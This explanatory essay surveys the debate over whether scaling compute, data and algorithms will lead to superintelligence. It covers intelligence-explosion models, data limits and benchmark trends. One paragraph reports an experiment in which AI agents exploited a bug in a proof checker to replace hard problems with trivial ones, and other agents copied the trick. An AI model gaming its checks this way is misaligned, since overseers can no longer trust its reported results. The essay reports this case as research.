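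Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, made a bold early case for scale from these curves. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and had much the same design. Branwen had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but they continued at GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen concluded that larger networks would keep developing more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data.

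Branwen also used the formula to estimate that another thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss from GPT-3's 1.73 to 1.24, or by nearly 30%. The essay gives GPT-2's loss as 3.3, but that figure uses base-2 logarithms, while the GPT-3 figure uses natural ones. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only about a quarter, not by half as the essay's figures suggest. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different collections of text, but the correction helps Branwen's case, since the predicted drop is at least as large in relative terms as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

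Branwen admitted that nobody knew what abilities such a drop would bring. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an early critique on LessWrong, pointed out that enthusiasts expected another leap in intelligence only because there had already been one, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A single comparison is weak evidence for a trend. By 2022, the year before GPT-4 was released, there was more evidence, and Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* judged that the hypothesis had held up.

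In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 online series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast human-level AI by extrapolating from the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. OpenAI had used perhaps 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4, and better algorithms had added another factor of 10 to 100. He expected effective compute, which combines both gains, to grow a further 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, and found it "strikingly plausible" that models would then be able to do the work of an AI researcher. This required only "believing in straight lines on a graph", he wrote. However, the straight lines are for effective compute. He linked compute to ability through an analogy with school years, and nobody has a unit for measuring ability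 that way.

### The strong and weak forms

In current common usage, the strong scaling hypothesis is that present methods, with enough compute and data, will be sufficient for human-level AI and perhaps for superintelligence. The weak hypothesis is that scale will remain the main driver of progress, but that developers will also need new ideas to get past particular obstacles and will find them along the way. *1.4 Scaling* credits both definitions to Branwen, but Branwen's essay instead used "weak" for the approach of DeepMind, which at the time hoped to reproduce a mammalian brain module by module and had to invent the right algorithm for each.

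The textbook lists OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and DeepMind's safety team as supporters of the strong form, based on statements from 2022 and 2023. Few specialists now seem to defend it literally. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's combination of pretraining, fine-tuning and test-time techniques will not reach human-level AI as it stands. Models still need, for example, a way to keep learning after training. Genewein's team thinks developers may be able to add such features piece by piece without replacing the basic approach, which is close to the weak form. Aschenbrenner's forecast also fits the weak form, because it relies on "unhobbling", his term for techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, that release abilities a model already has.

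People disagree about whether scale is still the main driver of progress. An estimate in *1.4 Scaling* attributes 65% of the gains in language models to more compute and data, and 35% to algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, puts the share from algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%. Recent disclosures from Anthropic fit the higher estimates for algorithms better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed that pretraining loss has kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). That figure includes post-training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes. Estimates for GPT-4 run from 0.8 to 4 × 10^25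 operations, so each of these Claude models used at most about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4. The largest Claude models may have used more, but much of the improvement since 2023 must have come from something other than bigger training runs.

### Why predicting text could teach general skills

Both forms assume that training on text can produce general skills. Branwen explains how by tracking a model's errors, in bits per character, as it trains. An untrained model's error is eight bits. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about five, and learning to spell brings it to three or four. At about two bits, the model has learned enough about how words go together for its sentences to start making sense. People's error on the same kind of text is about 0.7 bits.

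The remaining errors involve everything the model doesn't understand. If a story says that Janelle ate some ice cream, the next pronoun should be "she", but such cases are rare, so a model that always gets them right improves by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Keeping track of which people in a story are alive improves it by less than 0.0001 bits per character. The skills people most associate with intelligence therefore have some of the smallest effects on the loss, so a small drop in the average loss can accompany a large gain in ability.

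A model could also reduce its errors by memorising. Branwen suggests that a network could probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, and that memorising may be the easier solution early in training. But a large collection of text contains far more sums than a network can store, so as training continues, a network that can add will predict better than one that only memorises. Branwen thinks the same pressure leads models toward causal reasoning and working out what people believe.

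Genewein and colleagues connect this to the theory of universal prediction. Any good predictor can compress text by giving short codes to likely tokens. A token with probability p needs about −log2(p) bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. The ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, the predictive part of AIXI. Theoretical work suggests that this part could account for most of AIXI's abilities, and that training a large enough network to reduce prediction loss could in principle approach Solomonoff induction. On this view, pretraining is a rough but practical version of universal prediction, and developers can add planning to turn the predictor into an agent.

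Branwen also rightly cautions that many methods are universal in theory but useless in practice. A model might need more text than exists to learn the subtler skills, or it might use its capacity to store more and more facts. Genewein and colleagues warn that learning to predict other people's behaviour may not teach a system to make good decisions, because records of that behaviour may lack the causal information it needs. Finally, 0.7 bits is a human score. To do much better, a model would have to predict things that people can't, such as the numbers in a table of experimental results, and the preceding text may not contain enough clues.

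### Ten years of growth in effective compute

If more scale brings more ability, the next question is how much more scale there can be. Genewein and colleagues' three yearly factors compound as follows:

| Factor | Each year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |
| Larger investment | 2.5 | 98 | 9,500 |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 243 | 59,000 |
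| All three | 11.25 | 180,000 | 32 billion |
| Hardware and algorithms only | 4.5 | 1,800 | 3.4 million |

At their rounded rate of tenfold a year, the total increase is 100,000-fold after five years and 10-billion-fold after ten. After ten years, developers could run more copies for every AI system they can run today than there are people.

Investment growth is likely to slow first. Hardware has improved at about the assumed rate for six decades and algorithms for at least one, but the money has to come from an economy that grows by a few percent a year. A yearly budget of $100 billion that grew 2.5 times a year would reach almost $10 trillion after five years and about $950 trillion after ten, several times the world's current annual output. Unless AI made the economy enormously larger, investment growth would have to slow within the decade.

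Even if investment stayed flat, there would still be a lot of growth. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that better hardware and algorithms will cut the cost of running a fixed piece of work to a quarter each year. A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Results that only the richest developers can afford now would become cheap even if models got no smarter.

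But the factors are not independent, so the bottom row of the table may be too optimistic about training. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. In an invented example, a network design is only 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, some of the algorithmic progress might stop too.

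AI could also speed up the search for better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation at Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is roughly that AI has doubled the pace of progress. If so, the past average of threefold a year may be too low.

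### Millions of copies

Genewein and colleagues argue that developers could reach superintelligence even if individual systems stopped improving at about the human level. If effective compute kept growing, developers could run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a person. No copy would have to be a genius, provided that together they could outperform any human organisation.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the computers available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, or about a million working at 100 times human speed. He assumes that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. When he wrote, a leading AI company had a few hundred researchers.

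Even Aschenbrenner expects the gains to be far less than proportional. He thinks a million times more research effort would speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. If that relationship followed a power law, ten times as many researchers would make research only about 1.5 times as fast. Any work that AI could not do would also limit the overall speedup. If machines did 70% of a job instantly and people did the other 30% at their usual speed, the whole job would get done only about 3.3 times as fast. Aschenbrenner credits James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling counterargument, that academic machine learning already has tens of thousands of researchers who contribute surprisingly little to progress at the leading companies.

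Identical copies may also add little to one another. Human organisations benefit from dividing up work and from having members who know different things. Copies of one model can divide up work, but Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much of that variety they can supply. Suppose one copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem. If the attempts are independent, 1,000 copies have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if every copy fails because it lacks the same idea, a million copies will do no better than one. The group must also be able to recognise the right answer when a copy finds it.

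Mathematics suits large teams because a computer can check proofs. But if the checker is faulty, a mistake can spread quickly through the team. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

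In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large teams of agents will bring dramatic gains in capability. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic, but they think the main question may be which tasks groups can handle. This seriously qualifies their optimism, because they define superintelligence as outperforming human organisations on virtually all tasks, including those that are hard to divide or check.

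### Whether the newer kinds of scaling count

Developers now use extra compute for more than larger teams. Genewein and colleagues report that mid- and post-training, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Developers also let models think for longer. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that models could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that millions of tokens would correspond to months. He cited research on the board game Hex, in which about 16 times as much computing during play could replace ten times as much training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its combined index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, a change that began roughly when the leading companies turned to reasoning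 models and more reinforcement learning.

Genewein and colleagues say that the performance of today's models levels off fairly quickly as they use more compute on an answer. But developers can train the next model on the best answers produced this way, so that it starts from a higher level. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning from its own searches.

If all of this counts as scaling, the hypothesis becomes very hard to test. Someone who treats every successful technique as scaling would be wrong only if AI stopped improving altogether. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, was both a new technique and a new use for compute. A critic can say its success shows that the strong form failed, because bigger pretraining runs were not enough, while a supporter can say it confirms the weak form, because the necessary idea arrived. *1.4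 Scaling* uses the estimate that algorithms account for 35% of progress as evidence for both forms.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this by separating four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- **Scaling compute, models and data.** Nobody knows how reliably more scale will turn into more ability.
- **New algorithms.** Researchers might find a different kind of network or training method, but breakthroughs are close to impossible to forecast.
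- **Groups of agents.** A group might have abilities that none of its members has, though researchers understand such effects poorly.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI systems might speed up the research that produces better AI systems, in a process that could either accelerate or run out quickly.

Developers can pursue all four pathways at once, and progress on one can help the others. But scaling is the only one with past data that forecasters can fit a curve to.

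To make a scaling claim testable, researchers have to specify which quantity will grow, hold the method fixed and predict a result. They did this for loss with the 2020 formula and could do the same for reinforcement learning or for groups of agents. Some are already looking for "multi-agent scaling laws" that relate a team's performance to its size and cost. The weak form of the claim can be tested too. If developers held compute constant and their models kept improving just as fast, scale would not be the main driver. Anthropic's recent models suggest that this is at least possible, although the company may have needed a great deal of compute for the experiments behind its better algorithms.

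The argument about risk can use the broad version of the hypothesis, because a superintelligence built through reinforcement learning or from a team of agents would be no less dangerous than one produced by a larger pretraining run. However, people first came to trust scaling because of the regular curves for pretraining, and those curves are much weaker evidence about techniques nobody has invented yet.

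## The case that scaling falls short or levels off

The smooth curves that made people trust scaling also show how expensive each improvement is. Some critics doubt developers can keep paying for improvements, even if AI does much of the research. Others think more money would not help because a larger language model would still be the wrong kind of system.

### The price of a lower loss

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord quantified the complaint that scaling is expensive. Kaplan's team had found in 2020 that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. In the team's graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop/s-days.

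The graph looks more encouraging than this because both axes are logarithmic and their ranges fit the data closely, so any power law would appear as a straight line from one corner to the other. OpenAI's 2024 charts for its reasoning model o1 have a similar effect, showing accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line while each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. Computer scientists usually consider a method brute force if it needs exponentially more resources for steady gains. Ord adds that better algorithms cut the compute needed by about two-thirds each year without changing how steeply it rises. That may be too pessimistic if, as Davidson argues, many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs.

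The figure of a million also depends on measuring the whole loss, including the part that no predictor could remove. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that part makes up all but about 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, so no amount of compute could halve the total. But a developer could halve the avoidable 0.16 with seven times the parameters and seven times the data, or about 50 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but by the Forethought essay's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before.

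Although Ord considers the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", he gives several reasons why scaling could still be worthwhile. When researchers discovered the laws, developers had a lot of room to increase spending. A system that could do half of all human work would be worth an enormous training bill. Profits might also rise faster than technical measures of quality, so that profits from each model could fund the next until power, chips or data ran out. Developers might also reach a system good enough to take over the search for better methods.

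### The intelligence explosion

This last hope goes back to an argument Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could build a better machine than people could, and that machine could build a better one still.

Chalmers's amplification premise is a more careful version. AI1 is the first AI that is more intelligent than its creator, AI2 is the system AI1 builds, and so on. If every system can build a significantly more intelligent one, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. The argument depends on Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

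If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 50 generations. But Chalmers also considers a series in which the gains keep halving, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both series begin with the same 10% step, so no one could tell from a first success at self-improvement which one had started.

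Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis is plausible, at least over a limited range. A modest increase in intelligence might lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger. He suggests, for example, that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. The thesis needs to hold only for some class of systems, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Even if returns diminished, a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed could still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

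### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but objects to the assumption that growth would then stay fast through many rounds of self-improvement. The Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available, so it is poor evidence about the hundredth round. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but could not have designed a computer. The thesis therefore needs a link between intelligence and the distinct ability to design.

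He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, only by putting far more labour and capital into research. Replacing the researchers with machines would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

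Bottlenecks are another problem. An AI that writes better code in seconds may still have to wait for a training run, a new factory or a power station. Thorstad argues that even one step that is hard to speed up would slow the whole loop.

The chip example is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears, because research productivity fell far less than transistor counts grew. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and sustaining that pace required about 18 times as much research effort. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, they would have needed to become only slightly more than 18 times as productive for progress to accelerate.

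Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The transistor count of the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

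Linear gains may not be as modest as they sound, however. Chess and Go researchers measure skill by Elo rating, which is logarithmic. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. So when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is the correct one, which is a problem for both Thorstad and Chalmers, since "10% more intelligent" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale.

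### When growth speeds up and when it fades

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), partly with a mathematical model of when growth accelerates. The basic idea of such models is that AI progress makes further research harder but also supplies more researchers, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

A simple example uses a single number, r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so the size of the workforce depends only on how efficiently they run. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency requires total effort to quadruple. The workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If r is 2, total effort has to grow only 1.41 times, and the doubled workforce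 finishes in about 71% of the previous time. With a first doubling that takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11.0, 10.5, 10.0 | 8.2 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2, 3.0 | 3.3 years |

Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. But an r above 1 does not guarantee a rapid explosion. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. With r at 1.07, the total time would still be finite, but more than 22 years.

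The value of 1.07 is the central estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simpler models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. A self-sustaining explosion needs returns above 1 on both, a condition that simpler models leave out.

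The central estimate for capability is 3.45, which leaves a comfortable margin, so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined. The model includes only the computers that run automated researchers and leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments. Including these shortages would presumably lower the 49% figure.

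Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, criticises the data behind them. For example, analysts who measure research effort by counting published papers miss ideas that spread from universities to companies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual assumption that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. People can divide research into only so many useful pieces, so the millionth researcher may add almost nothing. The article concludes that automation will probably still produce an explosion, but that the usual evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

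Some results are more favourable to an explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include feedback from the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The answer therefore depends heavily on which feedback loops a model includes.

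Ord identifies a different weakness in all such models. They treat improvement as continuous, but in practice one system has to be built before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, growth can be extremely fast but cannot become infinite in a finite time. In the bottom row of the table, suppose every doubling requires a new model and training one takes at least three months. The acceleration then stops at the fifth doubling, and efficiency grows sixteenfold a year from then on. Ord thinks a likely course is a period of acceleration as machines replace people in this cycle, followed by fast but steady growth and eventually a plateau.

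Even sixteenfold growth a year would be alarming. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson similarly separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one with less demanding growth assumptions, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but self-improvement could credibly change what models can do, in ways that matter for safety, within a short time. Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against a burst that makes AI research a hundred times more productive and then fades. Such a burst could leave developers too little time to test what they had built.

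### Whether language models are the wrong kind of system

Even an explosion in efficiency might not produce superintelligence. Ord points out that even with unlimited effective compute, current designs and training environments might fail on tasks where answers can't be cleanly judged automatically. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and performance could level off on other problems. A company could then have a nearly free supply of excellent programmers and still lack a system with good judgement about which diplomatic strategy would prevent a war, for example.

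In their 2024 essay "AI scaling myths", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned extrapolating from scaling laws. They argued that these laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, and that no law guarantees new abilities will keep appearing as those guesses improve. They also expected a shortage of training data and saw commercial pressure toward smaller, cheaper models. Their argument about scaling laws remains a sound objection to the claim that superintelligence follows from those laws. It is less effective against broader forms of scaling, which use reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

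In their longer essay, "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether AI will reach superintelligence. They think biology severely limits people on relatively few real-world tasks, so machines may have little room to do far better on many others. For example, they doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events, because much of the difficulty lies in the events themselves. They also expect new methods to take decades to spread through the economy. Genewein and colleagues, who are more inclined to take superintelligence seriously, accept that human-level AI might be a normal technology with effects no larger than the internet's. However, slow adoption would do little to contain a system that was dangerous inside the company that built it. And in mathematics, where AI has now settled several famous open problems, there has turned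 out to be plenty of room to exceed the best human performance.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has long argued that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and if each token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 100-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. This version of the argument has not held up. Reasoning models write many thousands of tokens and often notice and correct their own mistakes, so the errors are not independent.

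LeCun also argues that text leaves out much of what people learn from the physical world. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. From this the child learns that unsupported objects fall and that things continue to exist when hidden, which people rarely write down. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build "world models", which learn to predict an abstract representation of how a situation will develop. The byte count exaggerates the gap, since neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical. People blind from birth also reason well. But they learn by touching and moving things, so LeCun may still be right that intelligence needs contact with the physical world.

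The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that neural networks generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data. In a September 2025 essay for *The New York Times*, written after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, he argued that scaling alone would not lead to human-level AI and that researchers should borrow more from the cognitive sciences. He favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A month earlier, the computer scientist Cal Newport had asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better, since companies seemed to have turned from larger pretraining runs to fine-tuning existing models. Progress since then counts heavily against the idea that AI would stall in 2025, but less against Marcus's objection, because many of the systems that improved so much rely on program interpreters and proof checkers, which are built from explicit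 rules.

Much of this dispute is about how large the missing pieces are. Genewein and colleagues think developers may be able to add them to the present approach one by one, and reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as an entirely new architecture. If the sceptics are right that a new architecture is needed, premise 3 is false as stated. That would not necessarily be reassuring, because someone who found a more efficient learning method could run it at once in data centres built for today's inefficient ones. Ord notes in his essay on the scaling paradox that such methods must exist, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet.

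### The shortage of training text

The supply of text is a more concrete limit. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality. They expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

The Chinchilla arithmetic makes the shortage look less urgent. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained once on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations to train. That is at least 270 times the compute used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Developers who train small models on much more data per parameter would run out of text with less compute. Even then, the corrected formula gives a data penalty of only 0.011 for 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.032 for 15 trillion.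 Developers have therefore already gained most of the reduction in average loss that more text can provide.

Rare skills hardly affect a model's average prediction error, and a model may need many examples to learn one. The most helpful information, such as the reasoning behind an expert's decision or the record of a failed experiment, is often unwritten or kept private by a company, so another trillion ordinary web pages would add little of it.

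The simplest remedy is to reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same data up to four times was almost as good as training on new data, but that the benefit faded with further repetition. Developers can also train on images, audio and video, which would partly answer LeCun's objection.

A more ambitious remedy is for models to produce their own training data. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each generation of a model indiscriminately on the output of the last, rare cases disappeared first and the results eventually degenerated. The outcome is different if something filters out the bad outputs, as the rules of the game did for AlphaZero. In mathematics and programming, developers can keep only proofs that pass a checker or code that passes its tests.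 Genewein and colleagues think data from simulations and from agents acting in the real world may help developers overcome the shortage relatively smoothly.

They are less confident about the filter, and warn that self-improvement might stall if evaluation methods cannot keep up in speed and quality. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but a proposed treatment for a disease of old age might need years of trials. The data shortage therefore seems least serious in fields where answers can be checked quickly and reliably, and most serious where only experience can show whether an answer was right. Progress under this limit would be uneven, and a system could become superhuman at hacking long before it was superhuman at medicine.

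### The abstraction barrier

More data of the same kind might also fail to supply new ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. A model trained on human writing learns concepts that people have already invented. It might combine those concepts faster than any person and still be unable to form new ones. The researchers imagine a model trained only on texts from before Newton. It could learn everything the scholars of the time knew, but it is unclear whether further scaling would ever lead it to Newtonian physics.

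Training a model on text written before Newton would push it only weakly toward discovering the law of gravitation. There is some reason to think it could find the law, since good prediction rewards a short rule that explains many observations, and this one would help it predict tables of planetary positions. But such tables would be a minute fraction of the text, and astronomers' existing rules of thumb would predict them nearly as well. On most of the remaining text, training would reward the model for reproducing the writers' mistaken beliefs about motion.

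Newton had much the same texts and did discover the laws, but he could also observe, experiment and spend years on a question that interested him. A fairer thought experiment would give the model instruments and plenty of time to reason, and would let it learn from the results. With these additions, the barrier seems to be more a limit of imitating text than of machines in general.

Nobody can run the experiment exactly as described, because far too little text from before 1687 survives to train a modern model. Researchers could choose a later date and test whether a model rediscovers ideas from after it, but they would have to make sure the training data contained no later text. Recent AI proofs are only indirect evidence, because most answer questions that people had already posed. A new theory that reorganised a field would be better evidence that a model had crossed the barrier.

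### Limits from computational complexity

Some problems seem too hard to solve with any amount of extra computing power. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but trying every combination soon becomes impossible as n grows. Genewein and colleagues note that people usually handle such problems with good heuristics and approximations.

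Until October 2026, sceptics could use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that some tasks must remain exponentially hard for AI. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst cases. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose running time grows more slowly, so arguments that depend on it no longer hold. The refutation did not make such problems easy, however, because a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential can still be too long to be practical.

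No one knows whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n. This is the P versus NP question. If no such algorithm exists, a superintelligence could not solve every large instance quickly, but neither can people. The limit also concerns the hardest cases, and engineers routinely solve practical instances with a very large number of variables. A machine with better heuristics could therefore far outperform people without solving the worst cases.

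## What the record of recent models shows about returns to scale

If scaling were levelling off, models' test scores should have started to rise more slowly by now. Checking this takes care because most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are useful only briefly. Nearly every model fails a new benchmark, and a few years later nearly every model passes it. In both cases, researchers can't use the scores to tell which models are better.

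### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this problem by joining many benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula for a model's score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

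The scale needs a fixed point, so the team gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65, and the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2, they would score 40% and 66%, so the same difference in capability produces a larger gap in scores on the harder test. Researchers can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models link the tests they did take.

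Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points. Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can describe a model's abilities. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. But on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for about 71% of the variation on average, which is good for such a simple assumption.

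### The trend and the record

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 167 by November 2026, so the record came roughly half a year early. The scores have margins of error of about three points either way, which makes it uncertain how early the record came, but they show no sign of levelling off.

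Scores on single benchmarks have risen more abruptly. The best model scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but that model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Scores rose even faster on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives 88% for Claude Fable 5, compared with less than 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. On the index, the same two models are only about 12.5 points apart.

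The index is good evidence about whether progress has slowed, but poor evidence about superintelligence. It has no mark for human performance, and that mark would differ for each kind of task. Its zero point is arbitrary, so it can't show that one model is twice as capable as another, let alone that a model is as far above people as people are above mice. The benchmarks also consist mostly of questions with known answers. A model with full marks on all of them would have matched the combined knowledge of the experts who wrote the questions, but its score would not show how far it could exceed that knowledge.

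### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR's measure does have a human reference point. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the model works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An expert who already knew the project might be much quicker.

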